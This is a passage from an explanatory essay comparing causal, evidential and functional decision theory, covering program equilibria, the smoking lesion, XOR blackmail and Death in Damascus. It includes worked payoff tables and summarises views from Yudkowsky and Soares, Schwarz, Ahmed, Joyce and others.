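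Barasz and colleagues design programs that try to prove what their opponents will do. If both programs simulated each other instead, each simulation would contain another simulation, and neither program would ever finish. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the axioms are sound, nobody can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

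It is less clear what two FairBots will do, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Vladimir Slepnev proved that they cooperate, using a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other one does.
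2. So if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate.
3. Step 2 follows from the programs' code, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both cooperate. Each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

The argument does not require the two programs to have the same code. FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate with each other, and the argument also holds for a version that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, if the limit is high enough.

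FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the unconditional cooperator. No program is best against every opponent, however, because a hostile programmer can always write one that cooperates with everybody except a chosen target.

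Oesterheld made simulation work with a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after about 100 runs on average, and both cooperate. A program that always defects earns an average of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 against Oesterheld's program. Eve and Fiona get the same figure for two-boxing against a 99% accurate predictor, because Oesterheld's program is in effect a predictor that errs 1% of the time when it faces a defector.

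*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the two repairs are compatible, because Oesterheld's program also cooperates with proof-based FairBots. But his approach works poorly with more than two players, because a program that has to simulate several opponents of its own kind can again run into an endless chain of simulations (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024).

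None of these results presupposes FDT. A program equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium in the game of choosing which program to submit. Carl would submit a FairBot because his opponent's program will read the code, so his choice of code causally affects what that program does. Barasz and colleagues took inspiration from alternatives to CDT and EDT and describe the game as analogous to Newcomb's problem, but their theorems concern what programs do, not what a rational agent ought to do. They say the results do not yet show that intelligent, rational agents would cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Their setting requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and perhaps impossibly long computations.

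### Letting the theories compete

Topper tested FDT by simulating its evolution. The main experiment used the payoffs of 7, 4, 10 and 1 and a population of 10,000 agents, divided equally among three types. Defectors, which represented CDT agents, always defected, and Cooperators always cooperated. FDT agents used a signal of their opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. In each generation, every agent played 100 games against random opponents. The simulation then copied 1% of the agents, choosing high earners more often, and removed 1%, choosing low earners more often. It also gave 0.1% of the agents a new type at random.

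FDT agents cooperated when the signal identified their opponent as another FDT agent and defected otherwise. In the first generation they earned 6.8 per game on average, compared with 6.1 for Defectors and 3.1 for Cooperators, and they eventually dominated the population. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. At about 65%, they could dominate the population again.

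FDT agents also took over when most of the population started out as CDT agents, but only when agents could change type at random. While FDT agents are rare, the signal is too unreliable for cooperation to improve their payoff, so they defect and get the same payoff as everyone else. The random changes then push the three types towards equal numbers, so FDT agents meet each other more often. When Topper turned these changes off, CDT agents continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one.

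Much of the outcome follows from the design. Topper stipulated that two FDT agents who receive the same signal make the same choice, and told the FDT agents this, so their reasoning about one another had to be correct. Agents also couldn't fake the signal. If they could, a defector posing as an FDT agent in a mostly FDT population would usually earn 10 instead of the FDT agents' 7. A simple rule such as "cooperate with anyone who seems to be your type" would have done as well as FDT without any theory of rational choice. Topper also left out EDT, calling it problematic and unpopular, so the experiment can't show an advantage over Eve, who would also cooperate with her own kind.

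The result of Topper's third game depends even more on how he programmed the CDT agents. (The second game is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes.) Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. A third of the players guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. In the first round, the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is correct, and the CDT agents guess 23.68. But Topper programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another when estimating the average. In a large population, a causal agent can predict the others' guesses without supposing that she influences them. If the CDT agents did this, both groups would correctly guess 20. Topper admits that his treatment of CDT here is "perhaps rather shallow".

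The experiments show that agents who can recognise their own kind, and who cooperate only with them, can spread while agents who always defect decline. The experiments are much weaker evidence that evolution favours FDT.

### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz agrees that our ancestors often faced problems like the twin prisoner's dilemma during our evolution, but he thinks such problems can also be solved by giving an agent different preferences instead of a new decision theory.

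In his version, Twinky and her clone have been arrested. If both confess, each serves 5 years, and if both stay silent, each serves 1 year. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10. A selfish Twinky who follows CDT confesses. If she instead cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, she wants to minimise the total. If the clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if Twinky also stays silent and 10 if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 years either way. Staying silent is now dominant, so CDT recommends it.

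In the million-dollar game, cooperating costs an agent $1,000 and gives the other player $1,000,000, so a causal agent cooperates if she gives the other player's payoff more than 0.1% of the weight she gives her own. Fiona needs the same 0.1% as her chance of facing a copy. The two thresholds also match in Topper's game, where a causal agent must give the other player's payoff at least half the weight of her own to cooperate.

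But the two solutions work differently against strangers. Fiona cooperates only if she thinks the other player's choice depends on hers, while the caring agent also cooperates with Carl. The caring agent then gets nothing and Carl gets $1,001,000. Topper's Cooperators behaved like this and earned the least of the three types, so natural selection would probably favour a more selective kind of concern.

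A functional decision theorist can also object that Schwarz has changed the problem. An agent who cares what happens to her twin is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and the dispute was about what a selfish agent should do. Schwarz concedes that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes, in a world like ours, if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think this makes FDT's recommendations right. If he had to design a successful agent for our world, he would build a causal decision theorist who cares about others. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he considers that a small loss because such situations practically never arise.

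## Smoking lesion and XOR blackmail: where EDT is said to lose

Eve, who follows EDT, has done as well as Fiona so far. She takes one box and cooperates with her twin, and both choices make her rich. Critics say she gets these cases right for a bad reason, which is that she responds to every correlation between her act and the things she cares about, even when acting on it would gain her nothing. Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". An agent manages the news when she picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had done, even though it does nothing to improve her situation.

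### A lesion in place of a predictor

The best-known example is the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms (1980). In its imaginary world, a lesion causes both smoking and lung cancer, and smoking itself does not cause cancer. People with the lesion love smoking, and 99% of them get fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

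For Eve, this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, as Gibbard and Harper noticed. If everyone with the lesion smokes and everyone without it refrains, then smoking corresponds to taking both boxes, and cancer corresponds to an empty box. Her calculation gives the same values as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she refrains.

Carl, who follows CDT, can also reuse his earlier calculation. Smoking has no effect on whether he gets cancer, so he values smoking $1,000 more than refraining, whatever his chance of staying healthy, and he smokes.

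Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, but almost all think Carl is right to smoke. Causal theorists use this agreement against one-boxers. They argue that one-boxing and abstaining from smoking both give up a sure $1,000 for good news about something the agent cannot change, so if abstaining is foolish, one-boxing is too. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent cannot consistently take one box and smoke.

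### How Fiona tells them apart

Fiona, who follows FDT, treats the lesion like the student's good memory and the predictor like the student's tutor. The predictor's forecast depends on what her decision function returns, but whether she has the lesion does not.

Her sum is less simple than Carl's, because the lesion acts on her through her preferences, and preferences are among the inputs to a decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give her two possible functions. One belongs to an agent who values smoking at $1,000 and the other to an agent who values it at −$1. Fiona doesn't know which of them she is running. When she supposes that the first function returns "smoke", she gains $1,000 only if that function controls her act, which means only if she has the lesion. If her credence in the lesion is p, smoking is worth p × $1,000 more than refraining, and nothing in the supposition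 changes p. (Critics have also tried to construct a lesion that FDT handles badly, in a case called Murder Lesion.)

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a test that distinguishes Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion by Carl's own standards, without presupposing FDT. Carl will sign a binding contract to take one box if it takes effect before the predictor makes his forecast, because signing makes the predictor likely to fill the box. He will refuse a binding contract not to smoke, even if it takes effect before any cancer spreads, because it does nothing for his health.

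Carl can accept this and still take both boxes. The contract would influence the forecast, but an act the next day comes too late to do so. The test undermines the argument that one-boxing must be foolish because refraining from smoking is foolish, but it doesn't show that someone who signed nothing should act as if she had.

### The tickle defence

Eells argued that Eve would smoke after all. Schwarz sets out his argument, known as the tickle defence, in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on a book by Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, which they can usually feel. If Eve feels the craving (the "tickle"), she probably has the lesion, and if she doesn't, she probably lacks it. Once she has checked, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Suppose she feels the craving and concludes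 that she has the lesion. Her chance of cancer is then 99% whether or not she smokes, which makes smoking worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000, so she smokes.

The defence assumes that the lesion works through a desire and that Eve knows her own desires. Bas van Fraassen questioned the first assumption by imagining a lesion that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that Eve's real choice is then whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the lesion. Schwarz accepts this reply but doubts the second assumption. An agent follows decision theory if she chooses the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, and she can do this without being able to report what they are.

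Ahmed suggests that deliberation would give Eve the missing information about her desires, as she became confident that she was going to smoke. Schwarz answers that the information would come too late. If she is certain that she will smoke, she has already decided, and if she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be bad news.

Schwarz also repairs the example by supposing that a faulty gene causes a craving so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. They all smoke, which is rational given what they want. Eve lacks the gene but doesn't know it. Refraining would be excellent evidence that she lacks it, so she refrains and gives up a small pleasure for nothing. Schwarz isn't fully sure that this story is coherent, and it requires that Eve not notice whether she has an irresistible craving.

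Eells also used the tickle defence to argue for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. A defender who wants Eve to smoke but also to take one box must therefore explain why self-knowledge removes the correlation between smoking and the lesion but not the one between her choice and the prediction. One possible explanation is that a craving may reveal all there is to know about a lesion, while a predictor may be 99% accurate even about people who know their own desires perfectly, so that their choice is still evidence about what is in the box.

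Yudkowsky and Soares ultimately reject the smoking lesion problem. They agree with Eells that it is contrived, because it requires an agent who doesn't know what she wants. They also object that if Eve lives among people who follow EDT, none of them smoke, so smoking cannot correlate with the lesion. The correlation must come from people who decide in some other way, and Eve must not know this. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. This is a considerable concession, since their abstract cites the smoking lesion as the problem in which FDT achieves more than EDT.

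In his referee report, Schwarz complained that the paper criticizes EDT using simple medical cases, even though Ahmed and Huw Price have argued, convincingly in his view, that such cases would have to be highly unusual. The only realistic Newcomb problems that Ahmed accepts are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, where Eve's cooperation is not obviously a mistake. But Schwarz doesn't think a counterexample has to be realistic. If EDT gives clearly bad advice in a coherent story, that is a serious problem for the theory, even if such cases rarely occur.

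### Cosmic rays and acts of probability zero

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look for simpler cases. In their cosmic ray problem, an agent may take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose Eve is almost sure that she will take the $1. If she takes the $100 instead, a ray has probably hit her, and she will lose $900 overall. So she takes the $1, as she expected. Carl and Fiona take the $100, because their choice doesn't affect whether a ray hits them.

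Eve's mistake depends on what she expects to do at the start. If she expects to take the $100, then taking the $1 would be evidence of a ray, so she takes the $100. Either expectation confirms itself, and a defender of EDT can ask why a sensible Eve would begin with the wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares object to her expectation making any difference at all. Carl and Fiona would take the $100 whatever they expected.

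Yudkowsky and Soares also say, as they do about Newcomb's problem, that an Eve who is *certain* of her act cannot evaluate the alternative, because it has probability zero for her. They conclude that if she is certain she will take the $1, she must take it. Schwarz calls this a mistake. In his reconstruction, the claim requires the expected utility of taking the $100 to be undefined, which many writers since Kolmogorov have disputed. It also requires any number to be greater than an undefined one, and he can't see why anyone would believe that. His criticism doesn't affect the cosmic ray problem itself, where both acts have nonzero probability.

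### The termite letter

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) devised a case in which Eve can know her own desires and still make the wrong choice. Later versions are called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of the two".

A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He also forecasts, without error, whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. He sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

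1. She has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter.
2. She has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

In the letter, the predictor explains this rule and asks for the money. Yudkowsky, in *Termite dilemma*, objects to the word "blackmail", and the predictor does not threaten the recipient. An ordinary blackmailer demands money in return for not causing a harm, but paying this predictor prevents nothing.

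Call an agent a payer if she would pay on receiving the letter and a refuser if she would not. The rule then has these results:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; pays and loses $1,000 |
| Refuser | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. The average losses are:

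- Payer: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000
- Refuser: t × $1,000,000

A policy of paying therefore costs $1,000 × (1 − t) more on average. The probability of termites is t on both lines, because the predictor finds out about the termites but has no influence on them. (The formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives a gap of the full $1,000, because it charges a payer even when no letter arrives.)

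Suppose that t is 10%, and that there are 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, with termites in 100 houses in each group. The predictor writes to the 900 payers whose houses have no termites, and they send him $900,000 in total. He also writes to the 100 refusers whose houses have termites, and they send him nothing. The payers have spent $900,000, and the same number of houses have termites in both groups.

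Eve decides after the letter arrives. Given that she has received it, she has no termites if she pays and has termites if she refuses. Paying is worth −$1,000 and refusing −$1,000,000, so she pays. In effect, she compares the 900 payers and 100 refusers who received letters. These payers are better off, but only because the predictor doesn't write to payers with termites.

In the original version, the agent is an artificial stock trader who sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher sends the corresponding letter and asks for $100 million. On average, the scandal costs the agent $600,000, and a policy of paying the researcher costs it another $99.6 million.

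The tickle defence doesn't help here. Eve can know exactly what she wants and what kind of person she is, but once she has the letter, it is still true that if she pays, the house is certain to be sound. Requiring her choice to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best when she supposes she has decided on it, doesn't help either. If she supposes that she has decided to pay, paying still looks best. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the only way to stop her is to reduce her probability of paying to zero, so that she cannot consider it, though even that may not work if Schwarz is right about acts of probability zero.

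### Two reasons to refuse

Carl and Fiona both refuse to pay. Carl refuses because paying would have no effect on the termites. When he considers paying, he holds the past fixed, including the letter and whether he has termites. Paying then makes him $1,000 poorer, however likely he thinks it is that he has termites. Once the letter arrives, he should be very confident that he has them, since he can foresee that he will refuse.

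Fiona asks what her decision function should return when its input includes the letter. A different output would change whether the predictor writes to her, but not whether she has termites. She therefore compares the two policies and refuses to pay, because a policy of paying would cost her $1,000 × (1 − t) more.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by asking what would have happened if Carl or Fiona had paid after receiving the letter, given that the house has termites. Carl answers that the letter would still have come, the termites would still be there, and he would have lost another $1,000. Fiona answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not sent the letter. Carl's answer requires an infallible predictor to have made a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign of what is wrong with CDT, although it costs Carl nothing in this problem.

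### Choosing before the letter arrives

Some defenders of EDT think Eve is right to pay. One of them, the LessWrong user jacob_cannell, argues this in the comments on *Found Paper* (2023), a post by the user the gears to ascension. The problem stipulates that the letter has arrived, so either Eve pays and the house is sound, or she refuses and it has termites, and the first outcome is much better. jacob_cannell adds that if Eve could commit herself before any letter arrived, she would commit to refusing, as Fiona would.

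The claim about committing in advance is correct as long as payers and refusers are equally likely to have termites. Before the letter arrives, Eve's choice of policy is then no evidence about whether her house has termites, and her calculation gives the same result as Fiona's. She would pay up to $1,000 × (1 − t) to bind herself to refusing.

But according to *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, this kind of reply works only if, before learning the crucial information, the agent fully understands the situation and has a chance to precommit. If Eve first hears of the predictor when she opens his letter, it is too late for her to precommit, and a greedy predictor has an incentive not to warn her.

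Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, suggests how Eve might manage without advance warning. If the predictor makes his forecast by simulating Eve, she cannot tell whether she is the real Eve or the simulated one. She therefore can't assume that a real letter has arrived, and her reasoning moves closer to that of someone choosing a policy in advance. Whether it moves close enough to make her refuse depends on how she should divide her credence between being real and being simulated. The suggestion doesn't apply if the predictor uses some other method.

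A committed evidentialist can accept that refusing is the better policy but that paying is the better act once the letter has arrived. Carl is in a similar position in Newcomb's problem, where he would have committed to one box before the forecast but takes both afterwards. Eve's position is harder to defend, because her payment does nothing about the termites. The commenter jacob_cannell disputes that the payment has no effect, arguing that perfect prediction is roughly equivalent to time travel. But the forecast determines only whether the letter comes, not whether the house has termites.

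### Paying to make bad news less informative

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT manages the news, but they think he chose the wrong example. Lewis based his charge on Newcomb's problem, but philosophers still disagree about the right answer there, and other theories recommend one-boxing without managing the news. Fiona takes one box because the forecast depends on her decision function. Meacham's Cohesive Decision Theory also recommends one-boxing, because it tells an agent, roughly, to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to at the beginning of her life.

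Isaacs and Levinstein offer a case called Torture, which has no predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in secret. If it lands heads, they will free their prisoner, John, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, he sees a coloured light in each of two rounds. The light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails, and green with 90% probability if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to guarantee that any later light is red. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. John is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

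Paying cannot affect the coin, so Carl and Fiona would keep the dollar. But if John is someone who pays, he may be in the second round, looking at a light he rigged in the first. That makes the red light weaker evidence of tails. Paying now is evidence that he also paid earlier, so EDT tells him to pay.

To put exact numbers on this, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round. Suppose John's light is dim and red. Out of 400 prisoners who pay and 400 who don't, the following numbers would see a dim red light at some point:

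| | Tails (torture) | Heads (freedom) | Chance of torture, given a dim red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners who don't pay | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Prisoners who pay | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

The kidnappers torture 200 prisoners in each group. Those who pay only see more red lights, which makes each one less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-prediction company to send false warnings as well as true ones. Eve wouldn't buy that service for the future, because it wouldn't reduce her migraines. But if she received a warning, she would be pleased to learn that she had already bought it. John's payment gives him the same kind of good news.

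Without the second coin, John might have the same experience twice, and philosophers disagree about how he should reason in that case. On a minority view, he should think torture about 84% likely whether or not he pays, so EDT would not tell him to pay. With the second coin, his two experiences always differ, and Isaacs and Levinstein argue that all the major views then support the figures in the table.

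They think Torture is a stronger case than XOR blackmail because it needs no exotic predictor and John tampers with the signal himself. He also has no tickle to consult, since the evidence comes from his actual choice. The case also weakens a favourite argument for EDT, that its followers end up richer in Newcomb's problem. In Torture, they are tortured exactly as often as everyone else and have less money.

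Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's advice, but they are sceptical of such requirements, partly because the requirements sometimes rule out every available act. They criticise classic EDT, in which an agent judges each act on the evidence she has at the time. If John followed EDT and could choose a policy before seeing either light, he would keep his money, because his chance of torture would be 50% whether he planned to pay or not.

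## Death in Damascus: where CDT is said to lose

In the earlier problems, Carl, who follows CDT, did not need to know what the predictor had done. Two-boxing and refusing to pay when he got the termite letter looked best to him whatever he believed about the things he could not influence. But when the predictor wants to be wherever Carl goes, he has to guess what it predicted, and his best evidence is what he himself is about to do.

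Gibbard and Harper introduced such a problem in 1978 by retelling an old story. Versions of it go back at least to the ninth century, according to Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019). A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper added that Death works from an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead from very reliable predictions. A person dies only if the book lists the city that person is in.

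*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a version in which fleeing costs $1. Carl, who values his life at $1,000, is in Damascus when Death announces that he will come for Carl tomorrow. Carl can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death is a perfect predictor who chose his city yesterday and cannot change it. Carl survives if he is in the other city.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
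| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

### Why the advice reverses

Let d be Carl's credence that Death will be in Damascus. Nothing Carl does now affects where Death will be, so he uses the same d for both acts:

- Stay: (1 − d) × 1,000
- Flee: d × 999 + (1 − d) × (−1) = d × 1,000 − 1

Fleeing is better if d is above 0.5005, and staying is better if it is below. But Death's forecasts are perfect, so Carl's confidence that Death will be in Damascus should equal his confidence that he will stay there himself. If he is sure he will stay, staying is worth $0 and fleeing $999. If he is sure he will flee, fleeing is worth −$1 and staying $1,000. As soon as he settles on either act, the other looks far better. Philosophers call this *decision instability*.

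Eve, who follows EDT, and Fiona, who follows FDT, have no such difficulty. Eve expects to find Death in whichever city she chooses, so she values staying at $0 and fleeing at −$1. Fiona gets the same figures, because Death's forecast depends on her decision function. Both stay in Damascus and die there, but each saves the $1 that fleeing would have cost.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

James Joyce argues that Carl should not act on his first calculation, because its result gives him new evidence. On Joyce's principle of Full Information, an agent should rely on an evaluation of her acts only if it uses all the freely available evidence about what those acts would cause. When Carl notices that fleeing looks better, he learns something about what he is likely to do, and therefore about where Death is likely to be.

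Levinstein and Soares work through an example in which Carl starts with a credence of 0.9 that he will stay. At that credence, staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. Carl knows that he tends to do what he thinks best, so he should become more confident that he will flee, though not certain of it. This makes him more confident that Death will be in Aleppo, so he has to evaluate both acts again. In the table below, the first and last rows come from their paper, and the middle two are invented to show how the process might go.

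| Credence that he will stay | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $100 | $899 |
| 0.7 | $300 | $699 |
| 0.45 | $550 | $449 |
| 0.5005 | $499.50 | $499.50 |

In the third row Carl has overshot. Staying now looks better, so he becomes more confident that he will stay. In the last row the two acts are worth the same, so he has reached an equilibrium and has no reason to adjust his credences further.

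This model of deliberation comes from Brian Skyrms. Carl should raise his credence in acts that look better than what he currently expects to get, but the model does not specify how far he should move at each step. At the start he expects 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $899 = $179.90, so fleeing gains credence and staying loses it. Armendt explains that an agent who adjusts continuously reaches the equilibrium without overshooting, while one who adjusts in jumps may overshoot several times before settling.

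Causal theorists disagree about what Carl should do once he reaches equilibrium. Joyce thinks he may go to either city, using any tie-breaking method he likes. Frank Arntzenius thinks an ideally rational agent would be in equilibrium all along, since it would never have the wrong credences. Armendt reads Arntzenius as recommending a *mixed act*, which would send Carl to each city with the probability in the last row. Levinstein and Soares read him as holding that CDT settles only what Carl should believe, and they object that a decision theory ought to guide action. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that proposing a mixed decision often depends on calculating expected utilities incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's view.

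Armendt thinks CDT needs neither addition. At every moment it ranks the acts by the agent's current credences, and a ranking that changes with new evidence is no more a fault than a good adviser changing their advice when they learn something new. Deliberation takes time, and if Carl has to stop early, he should do whatever looks best at that point. If he can already see that he is heading for a tie, he can stop deliberating and just pick.

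Armendt also uses this view to answer Andy Egan, who argued in 2007 that CDT endorses acts the agent confidently expects to turn out worse. One of Egan's cases involves a button that kills all psychopaths. Armendt replies that Egan takes advice that was right for the agent's earlier credences and applies it after they have changed. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, answers Egan by treating an agent's options as intentions. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, uses the model of deliberation to defend CDT in cases where deterministic laws of nature take the place of the predictor.

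### Paying a dollar to die in Aleppo

Levinstein and Soares find the result odd even if the deliberation is sound. An agent who picks a city at the equilibrium odds will flee almost half the time, and so will sometimes pay $1 to die in Aleppo, knowing all along that Death will be waiting there. According to a 2017 forum post, *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, such an agent values his position at $499.50, but agents like him lose an average of $0.4995.

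Carl can answer that he uses the $499.50 only to compare his acts and does not expect to receive it. If someone asked him whether he would be alive in two days, he would say no. The average loss is less than 50 cents, so the original problem is only a limited objection to CDT. If fleeing were free, Eve and Fiona would be indifferent between the two cities, as Carl is at equilibrium.

The forum post then argues that Joyce's version of CDT is an incomplete version of FDT. Suppose Carl chooses a probability x of fleeing instead of choosing a city, and a random process outside him then selects the city. Death can foresee this outcome too. If Carl takes this into account, he sees that he is sure to die whatever x he chooses, and that he will pay x dollars on average. His best choice is therefore x = 0, which means staying. The extra step changes the advice even though it makes no causal difference.

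A causal theorist should reject this calculation because it lets Death's location vary with a choice that Carl is only *supposing*. Joyce's agent revises his opinion about Death when he learns what he is inclined to do, as he would with any other evidence, but he still holds Death's location fixed when he compares his acts. The post's reply to this objection is that deliberating to equilibrium has already compromised strictly causal reasoning, but Joyce can deny this.

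### Ahmed's random coin

In 2014 Ahmed published a variation that costs Carl much more than 50 cents. In the version that Levinstein and Soares give, fleeing is free, and a stranger offers to sell Carl a truly random coin for $1, which he can flip to decide where to go. Death can foresee whether Carl will buy the coin, but he can't predict how it will land any better than chance. If Carl doesn't buy it, Death predicts perfectly where he will go, as before.

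With free travel, staying is worth (1 − d) × 1,000 and fleeing is worth d × 1,000. These add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. The coin gives Carl an even chance of avoiding Death, wherever Death is, so buying it is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 1 = $499. Whatever his credences, Carl therefore values at least one city above the coin, and he would turn the coin down even if it cost only a cent.

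But agents who turn down the coin all die, while about half of those who buy it survive. Eve and Fiona assign a value of $499 to buying the coin and $0 to going to either city without it, so they buy it. They would pay almost $500 for it. Levinstein and Soares doubt that even committed causal theorists would refuse the coin if they really met Death.

Schwarz, in *Dicing with death*, replies that Carl's deliberation may already give him what the coin offers. At the equilibrium he is undecided between the two cities, so something other than his reasons must break the tie, and to Carl it looks like chance. Ahmed's case depends on what Death can foresee about this tie-breaker, and Schwarz considers four possibilities. The table gives the average payoffs, converted so that a life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1.

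| What Death can foresee | Carl | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-breaker | $500 | $499 |
| Only the coin | $500 | $0 |
| Only the tie-breaker | $0 | $499 |
| Both | $0 | $0 |

Carl does better than Eve in the first two rows. In the second, Eve sees no difference between the cities and may simply decide on Aleppo, where Death will be waiting, while Carl's indecision saves him half the time. Ahmed's counterexample works only in the third row, and Levinstein and Soares build their version to match that row. They assume that Death can foresee any tie-breaking in Carl's head, since otherwise Death would not be a nearly perfect predictor.

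Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision even in the third row. If Death can foresee how the tie will break, an undecided Carl is sure to die, so his indecision is worth $0. By Carl's calculation, going straight to either city is worth $500 and buying the coin is worth $499. All of these are better than remaining undecided, so indecision is not an equilibrium. Buying the coin isn't one either, because an agent who is sure he will buy it thinks he could save $1 by going straight to Aleppo.

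No choice or state of indecision is then stable, which Schwarz admits is "a little awkward", but he finds the result less strange when the coin costs more. Suppose the price is both of the agent's arms. An agent who is confident that he will buy the coin must think that Death has no idea which city he will end up in, so he would have a fair chance of surviving with his arms attached if he went to Aleppo without buying it. Schwarz suggests that decision theory might give no answer here, or might need another rule for choosing among unstable options. If that rule ranked options by how good each looks to an agent who has settled on it, buying the coin would come first.

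In a later post, Schwarz is less comfortable with decision theory giving no answer, because he wants it to provide instructions for building an ideal agent. He imagines a Death who is right only 60% of the time and has a sister who kills anyone still undecided. The agent should surely pick one of the cities, even though he will then wish he had chosen the other. Schwarz concludes that causal theorists need to say something about problems with no equilibrium, but he isn't sure what.

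### Could Death really know?

*On Dicing with Death*, Lu's undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, defends CDT's refusal to buy the coin. Lu accepts Ahmed's arithmetic but denies that buying is the only rational choice. If Carl can randomise in his head, or by flipping the dollar's worth of change in his pocket, he has no reason to pay a stranger to do it for him. If he can't, Lu finds it hard to see how Death could predict a choice that even Carl doesn't know at the end of his deliberation.

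Lu considers two ways in which Death might predict Carl's choice. He could look for patterns in Carl's past behaviour, but Carl has never met Death before, so there are no similar cases to learn from. Or he could simulate Carl's reasoning, but the simulation would only reach the equilibrium, where Carl has no reason to favour one city over the other.

The second argument overlooks that something in Carl's brain breaks the tie, and a complete simulation would include it. Levinstein and Soares compare the process to a pseudo-random coin, which looks random to the person who flips it but is predictable to someone who knows enough. If Carl is a computer program that breaks ties by a fixed rule, for example, anyone with a copy can run it and see where he goes.

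Lu also offers a pair of penalty kicks to explain why buying the coin seems so attractive. In both, a footballer faces a goalkeeper who has saved 99% of the penalties in his career. She has a gadget that makes the direction of her kick random but leaves a small scar on her hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches her movements until she strikes the ball, so she should use the gadget, as CDT recommends. In the second, he makes his prediction when she walks onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget would then scar her hand without helping her score, and that people who want to buy Ahmed's coin are confusing the two cases.

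The second kick is a good test of intuitions, but it does not obviously favour Carl. If the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties with his eyes closed, footballers who choose a side score once in 100 attempts, while those who use the gadget score about 50 times. Someone who would buy the coin will probably want the gadget too. A reader who shares Lu's verdict may just doubt that anyone could save so many penalties that way. Lu accepts that causal agents will fare badly if the case is possible and they cannot randomise for free, but attributes this to the unfavourable situation they are in.

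### Death on Olympus

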